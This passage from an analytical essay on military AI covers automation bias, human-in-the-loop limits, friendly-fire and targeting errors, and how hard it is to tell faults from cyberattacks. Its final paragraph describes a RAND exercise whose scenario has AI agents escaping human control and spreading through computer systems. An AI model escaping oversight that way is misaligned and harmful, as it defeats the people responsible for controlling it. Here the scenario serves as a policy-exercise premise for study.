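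Much of the letter concerns policy. The senators objected to the administration's decision to revoke National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive on AI in national security. They also objected to the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy, which in their view treats governance requirements as obstacles to adoption.

Warner and Reed took CNN's account seriously, but their letter adds no evidence that it is true. Although both senators have access to classified briefings, they cite "a public report" on the ship and refer only to a "potential" AI hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output. As members of the minority party, they could also ask for an investigation more easily than they could force one.

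Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, raised both incidents again in late October, in a letter mainly about President Trump's reported use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. They requested a White House briefing by 11 November. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they wrote that the ship incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China". The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that neither incident shows that Grok was involved. Like the senators, the two congressmen were still relying on press reports.

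### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, while the House letter counts 123 children killed.

The most specific explanation is that the target data were outdated. People briefed on an investigation's preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had prepared the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school. Lawmakers then asked whether a person had verified the target, and Air Force Times reported that they were still waiting for an official answer.

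The correct information may already have been in the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Report's Russian-language article *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) cites CNN as reporting that commanders had disregarded a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date. If either account is right, someone had to connect the warning to the school and remove it from the target list, and new sensors or a better image-recognition model would not have been enough to save it.

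AI's role in the strike is disputed. The senators' letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blame humans. Both accounts could be true, since people may have failed to update a database and software may then have turned the old entry into a target that looked current. But the public evidence does not establish that software did this at Minab, and a missile can be given coordinates from an old database without any AI.

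A more indirect explanation is that AI let American forces strike so many targets that nobody had time to check them. This is plausible, since they hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but it is less convincing as an excuse. If comparing each target with recent images took 15 minutes, checking 1,000 would take 250 hours, which 32 people could finish in an eight-hour shift. Because the United States started the campaign, staff could have done much of this work before the first strike.

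The military may not have had enough trained targeting specialists. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder reports that he also said the targeting field had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. This shortage, which AI did not cause, gives commanders a reason to rely on software and leaves fewer people who can catch its mistakes.

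The strike on the school in Minab shows how bad information can kill people, but the reported error was about what the building was used for. American commanders could have made it without misreading Iran's intentions, and the two countries were already at war. The strike could still have caused a misperception in Iran, because Iranian leaders could not see the American database and could easily have concluded that the attack was deliberate.

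### The jets over Kuwait

In the first days of the war, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. When US Central Command announced the losses on 2 March, it described active combat with Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and did not mention AI. An AI fault is possible, as it is wherever software helps to identify aircraft, but that does not show that one occurred.

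The incident does show how quickly a crew under attack can mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. The United States and Kuwait did not fight over it because each knew the other was an ally. If the jets had been Chinese or Russian, Beijing or Moscow would have been far more suspicious of Kuwait's explanation.

| Case | What was wrong | AI's role | Steps towards unintended escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
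| Chinese ship | A report misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapons components | Reported by anonymous sources; the Pentagon did not respond | Unnoticed false picture, misperception of what a Chinese ship was doing, preparations to board; no escalation |
| Minab school | Target data reportedly did not show the school | Disputed | False picture and a deliberate strike, but no known misreading of Iran's intentions |
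| Jets over Kuwait | Air defences fired on an ally's aircraft | Not established | Mistaken identity and weapons fire, but no escalation between the two allies |

The ship case contains most of the causal chain. Commanders did not know that their picture was wrong, so the question of attribution never came up, and they went straight from the false report to preparing to board the ship. The chain ended when officials checked the intelligence.

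### The same mistakes without AI

Human analysts have made very similar errors. In 1993, American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks. Saudi inspectors, with American advisers present, then searched it in the port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. This is evidence against the claim that a boarding in 2026 would probably have started a war, but it is only partly reassuring because in 1993 the United States was not fighting Iran and China's navy was far weaker.

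Minab also has a precedent in NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had used a poor method to locate a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the strike but failed to stop it. No language model was involved. The Chinese government found the American explanation hard to believe.

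Friendly fire can occur without AI when a crew mistakes an incomplete picture for a complete one, as happened when the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and two returning Super Hornets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The account refers to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working properly.

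These precedents show that such errors can happen without AI. Three incidents from one war are not enough to determine whether AI makes them more common. That would require comparing the error rates of similar intelligence reports written with and without AI, which are not public. One of CNN's sources said that the ship case was not isolated, but a list of AI errors would still need to be compared with a list of human ones.

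The ship case suggests how AI can let errors through faster and with fewer checks. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. An analyst working without AI might have needed to ask a shipping specialist about the manifest and a signals specialist about the intercepts, and either could have objected. With a chatbot, one person can combine the two kinds of intelligence without consulting either specialist.

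Fluency is harder to assess because the text of the report is not public. American analytic standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty. An analyst who has spent a day on a doubtful manifest usually remembers which part was doubtful, but one who let a chatbot do that work has only its fluent summary and may not know which sentence to question. The same officials worried that younger analysts, who are used to these tools, may trust them too readily. This is an impression from experience, and experiments on trust in AI can test it more directly.

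AI made an unchecked claim look like a verified report, which is the change that CNN's account supports best. A standard format used to be modest evidence of human work, since someone had to gather the material, arrange it and write it up. It never guaranteed that the contents were true, as the *Yinhe* incident shows, but it gave busy officers a reason to take a report seriously. When software can produce the format in seconds, the format is no longer evidence of that work, but officers may keep trusting it out of habit.

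A label saying that AI had drafted the report might have prompted an earlier check, though labels become less effective once most reports carry them. Showing which source supports each claim would help more, because a reader could then compare the sentence about nuclear components with the manifest. American officials told CNN that military and intelligence organisations use different tools under inconsistent safety standards, and have no common rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations.

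The officials who stopped the boarding also had time to recheck the intelligence, which others may not have. A cargo ship sailing at 15 knots covers only 360 nautical miles in a day, so a navy can review the intelligence and still intercept the ship the next day. If an unidentified aircraft will be overhead in five minutes, a destroyer captain doesn't have time for that kind of review.

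## How people judge AI output and take over when it fails

Military procedures usually leave the final decision to a person. In the case of the Chinese ship, people stopped the error, though late. This safeguard works only if the person doubts the AI when it is wrong, believes it when it is right, and can carry on without it when it fails.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two errors that result from automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when the destroyer's captain fires because the display labels an airliner a fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Requiring someone to review every alert can catch errors of commission, but not errors of omission, because in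 those cases there is no alert to review.

Automation bias means relying on a system more than its record justifies, or ignoring plain evidence that it is wrong in the current case. Relying on an accurate system is not in itself a bias, since an officer who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will do better than one who disputes its output every time. Experience does not necessarily help. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

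Algorithm aversion is the opposite of over-reliance. People reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, even with evidence that the algorithm does better. They distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) attributes both problems to miscalibrated trust, in which people expect more or less of a system than it can deliver and so use it too much or too little.

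Whether too much or too little trust in a system is more dangerous in a crisis depends on what the system reports. An officer who believes a false missile warning may start a war that an officer with a general distrust of computers might have prevented by dismissing the warning. But if the system correctly identifies an aircraft as an airliner, the distrustful officer is more likely to shoot it down.

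### Loss of skill

An officer may know that the system has failed and still be unable to take over its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest, to the operator. The operator also has to watch the machine in case it fails, which people do badly when almost nothing happens for hours. The operator's skills fade for lack of practice. When the machine fails, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice has to handle a problem that takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

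Bainbridge also pointed out that someone who controls a process by hand knows what it has been doing for the past hour, while someone who takes over suddenly has to work that out first. Similarly, if the map at a headquarters went blank, officers who had plotted the ships themselves would remember roughly where the ships were and which way they were heading, but officers who had only glanced at the map when it showed an alert might not.

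Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes concern after the crash that protective automation was eroding pilots' skills, but also notes that a rush of alarms made it very hard for the crew to understand what was happening. Skill loss was therefore probably only part of the cause.

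The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system provides a military example of skill loss. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that some of the skills Patriot control officers needed for situational awareness "have atrophied". The briefing attributed this to 12 years of training that had concentrated on ballistic missiles at the expense of aircraft. Skills can be lost through this kind of neglect without automation, although automation makes it easier. The evidence that AI itself erodes the skills of headquarters staff is still mostly extrapolated from cockpits and control rooms.

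### Two experiments with aircraft

The best direct evidence on automation bias in a military task comes from one experiment run on two groups. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

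Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail, and practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and was either right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions, and participants in a ninth received no advice.

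In the nine-country study, people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for the drop among the most knowledgeable people is thin because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

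The 25% also includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not an error rate. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser who might know the answer.

The West Point study measured mistakes more directly. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and it looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to tell that the advice was wrong. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, and the public did so 18.2% of the time. These figures adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. But the cadets made only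 20 such errors in total, so the size of the gap is uncertain. (The paper also gives unadjusted rates of 3.9% and 9.0%. These seem to be lower because they count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

The study found almost the same rate of algorithm aversion among cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%). Its measure is too crude to show that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, as the results would suggest if taken literally. Cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and the advice was presumably right in about half of them, or 258. The paper counts 229 of these as aversion because the cadet did not switch answers. But cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so in most of these rounds they had probably already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge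 that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

Knowledge of AI mattered in the nine-country study but had no significant effect on errors in the West Point analysis. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, since the West Point analysis covered only 870 rounds and tested for a straight-line effect. It could easily have missed a curve that rises and then falls.

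The studies also differ on which advisers people followed. In the nine-country study, participants switched most often on the advice of a well-tested human, but preferred an AI to a human if both were still in testing. The cadets treated humans and AI almost alike, but switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). How well an adviser has been tested is a better reason to trust its advice than whether it is human.

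The cadets were more careful, but the experiment cannot show that their training was the reason. They were much better at the task than the comparison group, which got 52% of the practice rounds right, and the adjustment for practice scores may not fully remove that advantage. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they were trained. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed enough to matter, but that is debatable.

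### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their movements. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data but the crew had misread it.

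The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. An operator picked up a military identification signal and reported an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still pointed at the airfield after the airliner left. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the published schedule for the flight but missed it, partly because the room was dark and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

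The ship's consoles correctly showed the airliner climbing steadily. But the petty officer compiling the air picture reported that it was descending towards the ship, and was shouting by the end. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, though they may not have concluded this independently. The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without looking at the console directly in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain, who had known of the aircraft for less than five minutes, fired when it was about nine nautical miles away.

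A Navy medical team suggested that "scenario fulfillment" could explain the mistake. Once the petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected readings that did not fit. Jervis's argument about expectations describes the same effect, which here would have occurred within half a minute. The investigation's reviewers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because a fighter at that height and distance could still have attacked.

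*AI Safety and Automation Bias* and the West Point paper both state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the West Point paper uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Crowe's review contradicts this, noting that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft and that this remained a human judgement. The crew supplied the F-14 label themselves. They got the altitude wrong even though the system displayed it correctly, and the air-defence officer mistakenly trusted a colleague over the console.

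During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew accepted the classification and fired, believing they were defending themselves.

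Commanders then had crews keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look before any further launch, but left the software in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the non-existent target, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it. The safeguard failed because the officer either did not know or had forgotten that the software would fire once a launcher was ready.

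These two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach might suit defense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software misclassified even one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

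The crew of the *Vincennes* could have caught their mistake by checking the right console. Looking more closely at the classification would not have helped the Patriot crew, because the classification itself was wrong. They needed information from elsewhere, such as a call to air controllers who knew where the Tornado was. The task force found that such links were often weak and that a battery could be "very much alone". To prevent both kinds of accident, a military therefore needs clearer displays and a source of information that does not pass through them.

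Neither system was AI in the modern sense. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one military system do not automatically apply to another, and today's image-recognition models fail in different ways from Patriot's hand-written rules. But the people who use these models still have prior expectations, answer to superiors and have very little time to decide.

### Time saved and time spent checking

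In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that leaders must spend extra time verifying what AI reports in nuclear early warning, where a missile may take less than 30 minutes to arrive. They argue that this could use up the extra decision time AI is meant to give people by detecting threats faster.

A system's high average accuracy does not rule out that a particular warning is one of its rare mistakes. AI can also make errors that no human observer would, so officers cannot rely on their sense of which mistakes are likely. Because modern models are opaque, finding out why a system raised an alarm takes time and may be impossible.

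Suppose leaders have ten minutes from the first sign of an attack. Without AI, detection takes four minutes and checking takes two, which leaves four to decide. AI cuts detection to one minute, but because the officers cannot see how it reached its conclusion, checking now takes six. Only three minutes remain:

10 − 1 − 6 = 3.

In this example with invented numbers, AI makes detection three minutes faster, but leaders have one minute less to decide. AI would give them more time only if checking took less than five minutes.

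| | Detection | Checking | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| With AI and a longer check | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| With AI and the same check | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| With AI and no check | 1 minute | 0 minutes | 9 minutes |

The argument depends on checking taking longer with AI, but Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements showing that it would. If officers check a satellite warning by waiting for a ground radar to detect the same missiles, they wait as long with AI as without it, so AI still saves time. Checking is more likely to take longer when the AI has combined many sources and someone has to work out how it reached its conclusion.

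Skipping the check, shown in the last row of the table, may be the most dangerous option because it looks the best. Leaders gain nine minutes to think, but they spend them deciding how to respond to an attack that may not be happening.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Governments often answer concerns about military AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the system's output before anyone acts on it. The West Point experiment provides some evidence that this check is well worth having because it stops most errors. At the rates observed, cadets would adopt about eight of every 100 wrong identifications made by an AI, and comparable members of the public would adopt about 18.

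However, those rates come from rounds in which the right answer was visible. In the harder rounds, one of the three distinguishing features was completely hidden, and participants could not verify the advice. A commander who sees only a red symbol on a map is usually closer to the situation in the harder rounds.

Better AI would make fewer mistakes, but people might catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 500 of an AI's labels and found them all correct may decide that checking more is a waste of time.

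Organisations can further weaken human checks on AI output. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports by the Israeli magazine +972 about AI systems that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazine that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are probably wrong, and attribute the results to the error rates that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the humans in the loop were working as intended, and the problem was what their superiors had told them to approve.

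Fear of blame may also discourage people from overruling a machine. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the system takes personal responsibility if the override goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the AI. But following the system does not always protect people from blame. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

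Hawley is sceptical of human supervision in general. He writes that developers and users of air defence systems often assume little more than "a warm body" at the console meets the requirement for human control, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He thinks people are very bad at staying alert for long periods while a machine does the work. In 2004, a general asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had described the problem in an Army paper 12 years earlier.

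The best reply to this scepticism is that people check better when their training and equipment help them. Since 2003 the Army has added oversight of Patriot's firing decisions, included similar incidents in its training, and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crowe recommended displays that separate crucial information from the rest, and asked the Navy to look into showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Measures like these would probably have helped in both cases. But Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had still not substantially lengthened Patriot training. Design can also do harm, as in research cited by Kahn and colleagues where explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

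A human in the loop is therefore a useful but insufficient safeguard. It works best when the person has independent information, enough time, recent practice and a superior who will tolerate a refusal. Crises tend to take away the time and the tolerance for refusal, and reliance on AI can deprive the person of independent information and recent practice.

Very little of the experimental evidence comes from soldiers under stress. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but its participants were students who took a 12-minute online survey for a little course credit. They had only seven or ten seconds to answer, but they were in no danger. War games with AI advisers imitate a crisis more closely, but the players are not in danger either. The *Vincennes* and Patriot investigations describe people in combat,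 but they cover only disasters. No board of inquiry examined the crews who doubted a wrong classification and held their fire, so there is no way to calculate how often that happens. In 1988 General Crist suggested that the Navy consider a programme of realistic battle simulations to measure how stress affects command crews. A similar experiment with serving officers, an AI that is sometimes wrong and a display that sometimes goes dark would reveal far more than another survey.

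## Telling a fault from an attack, and finding who was responsible

Suppose the headquarters directing the destroyer loses its map at ten past two in the morning, in the second week of threats. The symbols stop moving and then the screen goes grey. It would look the same whether a supplier had installed a bad update or a hostile navy was about to attack. Before the admiral can choose between phoning the supplier and waking the defence minister, the staff need answers to four questions:

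1. What was lost?
2. Was it a fault or an attack?
3. If it was an attack, who carried it out?
4. What did they intend?

Technicians find out what was lost by testing one link after another, and they may be able to tell from network logs whether someone broke in. Finding out who was responsible usually takes an intelligence agency, and intent is largely a matter of political judgement. Answering one of these questions may leave the next unanswered. In 1961 American commanders knew that they had lost contact with their warning radars but not why, and in 2022 Pakistan knew that a BrahMos missile had come from India but not whether India had meant to launch it.

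The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also treats responsibility and intent as separate problems. A government that is unsure who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country or fail to respond. Intent is hard to judge even when the government knows who was responsible, because a spy inside a command network and a saboteur preparing to shut it down may need the same access.

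*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a game-theory paper by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), sorts the possible mistakes into false alarms, detection failures and misidentifications. All three have happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to run a test. For more than a year, while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking their centrifuges, Iranian engineers attributed the failures to faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998 American investigators at first blamed Iraq for a series of intrusions that three teenagers had carried out.

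### Why the cause is hard to find

A technician can look for the burnt-out part in a failed radar set, but an AI system can fail without any broken part. Suppose the system keeps running, but the number of launchers on its map falls by half overnight. The launchers may have driven into a tunnel, their crews may have found better netting, the supplier may have changed the model, or someone may have tampered with it. Running yesterday's model on today's video would expose a bad update fairly quickly. If both models miss the launchers, the cause could still be the tunnel, the netting, or tampering that began last month.

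Kunertova calls such failures "normal accidents", which arise when the many parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody planned. The experts at the Atlantic Council workshop said that AI and autonomy make deniability more plausible. A government whose drone attacks a ship can blame the software, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

There are also many possible suspects. RAND's 2026 study found that cyberattacks, jamming and operations against satellites are relatively accessible as well as hard to attribute, so a small state or a criminal group may be able to carry out attacks that once required a great power. Many of the targets belong to companies, which hold the logs, so a military that rents the service has to ask for them.

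On 24 July 2025, Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine's forces rely on for battlefield communications, failed along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews had flown combat missions without a video feed, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. Once the network had mostly recovered, a Starlink executive explained that the company's own software had failed, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Global Starlink outage affects Ukrainian soldiers on the frontlines*. Until then, a soldier could reasonably have suspected Russia, or even the network's owner, Elon Musk, since Ukraine's access to Starlink had been a source of tension for years. The outage was worldwide, which was an early clue that Ukraine was not the target, but the attack on the Viasat network three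 years before had also spread far beyond Ukraine.

### How much a blackout says about an attack

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how strongly a leader should suspect an attack when the picture goes blank. In this example, a fault blanks the picture on one day in 1,000, and an attack would blank it half the time. In quiet times, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000.

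Take a million quiet days. Ten bring an attack, and five of those attacks blank the picture. Faults blank it on about 1,000 other days. Only 5 of the 1,005 blackouts come from an attack:

5 / (5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.5%.

Now let a crisis raise the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100. A million such days would bring 10,000 attacks and 5,000 blackouts from attacks, while faults would account for 990:

5,000 / (5,000 + 990) ≈ 83%.

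But crises also strain equipment. Staff run the system day and night, every feed is open, and suppliers rush out fixes. If heavy use makes faults five times as common, they cause 4,950 blackouts:

5,000 / (5,000 + 4,950) ≈ 50%.

| Conditions | Blackouts from attacks, per million days | Blackouts from faults, per million days | Chance that a blackout means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
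| Crisis | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |
| Crisis, with heavy use | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% |

The blackout is equally strong evidence of an attack in the first two rows. Its probability is one half on a day with an attack and one in 1,000 on a day without one, so it is 500 times as likely when there is an attack. The two rows differ in how strongly leaders suspected an attack beforehand. Heavy use of the system weakens the evidence by making faults more common, which lowers the factor from 500 to 100. An admiral who remembers the peacetime fault rate but forgets the strain on the system will put the chance of an attack at 83% when it should be 50%.

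Heavy use also produces more scares. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of at least one blackout from an ordinary fault rises from 3% to about 14%.

The starting estimate of 1 in 100 is the least certain number. Nobody has records of thousands of similar crises to base it on, so it reflects how worried the leaders are. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the chance that a blackout meant an attack would be 33%, or 9% with heavy use. Leaders who raise the starting estimate because of the blackout count the same evidence twice.

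Quick checks can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the supplier confirms that it installed an update in the hour before the blackout. Suppose also that 40% of faults follow an update that closely, while only 2% of attacks happen to. That confirmation is then 20 times as likely after a fault as after an attack, so a phone call could lower the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to about 5%. But a clever attacker might attack through the same channel as the updates, and something close to that happened in 2022.

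### The attack on Viasat

Viasat, an American satellite company, provided broadband across Europe through its KA-SAT network. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reported that Ukraine's military relied on the company for command and control and lost communications at the start of the war.

According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, the attacker got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect from outside, and reached the part of the network from which engineers manage customers' modems. At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic. While staff struggled to force them offline, other modems began dropping off the network, slowly at first and then, from about 04:15, in large numbers across much of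 Europe. Tens of thousands dropped off because the attacker had sent them legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in their memory.

Accounts differed even on what was lost. Viasat said that the damage was limited to a consumer part of the network, which a subsidiary of another company, Eutelsat, ran for it, and that government users on the part it managed directly were unaffected. Western officials described a serious blow to the Ukrainian armed forces. These accounts may both be right, because Viasat sold through distributors and rarely dealt with the people who used the modems, so Ukrainian units could have been among its "consumers" without the company's knowledge. Accounts also differed on whether the modems could be repaired. Viasat's overview states that a factory reset would restore them, while the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an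 hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) quotes the company as saying that they could not be repaired.

Telling whether it was a fault or an attack was much easier, because the flood of malicious traffic was visible from the first minutes and Russian troops crossed the border about an hour after the attack began.

Identifying the attacker took longer. SentinelLabs, a private group of security researchers, tied the attack to Russia in March. The Hill's *US officials say Russia behind hack of Ukrainian satellite communications* reports that by late that month American intelligence analysts had concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was responsible, but a White House spokeswoman still had no attribution to share. Britain, the European Union, the United States and other allies publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days after the attack. ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments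 finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government, Viasat cyber attacks* puts the delay down to the higher confidence that governments need before they go public. The British statement blamed Russian military intelligence for an earlier set of attacks on Ukrainian websites, but for the Viasat attack it named only Russia. Viasat would only "recognize" that governments had identified who they believed to be responsible, according to The Record's *EU, UK blame Russia for Ukraine satellite hack*.

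The attackers' intent was clear to anyone who looked at Ukraine, but an official in central Europe who knew only that wind farms had been disrupted on the morning a war began might well have suspected a deliberate attack on NATO's energy supply. The disruption was probably a side effect of an operation against the Ukrainian military.

### Time needed and time available

| Incident | Time until the cause or culprit was known |
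|---|---|
| Starlink outage, 2025 | About two and a half hours |
| Intrusions at the Pentagon, 1998 | About three weeks |
| Viasat, 2022 | About a month for American analysts, 75 days for a public statement |
| Stuxnet | More than a year before anyone recognised an attack |

The destroyer's captain has five minutes, and leaders warned of nuclear missiles have less than thirty. No investigation in the table would have finished in time.

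The comparison is a little unfair, because it took 75 days to accuse Russia in public, but Ukraine's generals already knew who was invading. A leader deciding whether to put air defences on alert can act on much weaker evidence than a diplomat building a case for sanctions. Many crises last for days or weeks, which is long enough to rule out a bad update, though not always to find a hacker. The delay is a serious problem only for decisions that cannot wait, such as whether to use a weapon before the enemy destroys it.

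Slow attribution does not necessarily make people more aggressive. In the survey experiment *Responding to Uncertainty*, late discovery and uncertain attribution both reduced public support for retaliation, after physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 Americans, also found less support for retaliation when attribution was less certain. But respondents gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies, and relied on their existing views of the suspected country. Restraint is therefore weakest between rivals, where it matters most. The respondents were members of the public answering questions about hypothetical attacks, and a cabinet that has secret intelligence but has lost situational awareness might behave differently.

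### RAND's exercise on an attack of unclear origin

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run had between 11 and 14 players, for a total of 50. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

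The players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attacks came from AI agents that had escaped human control and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

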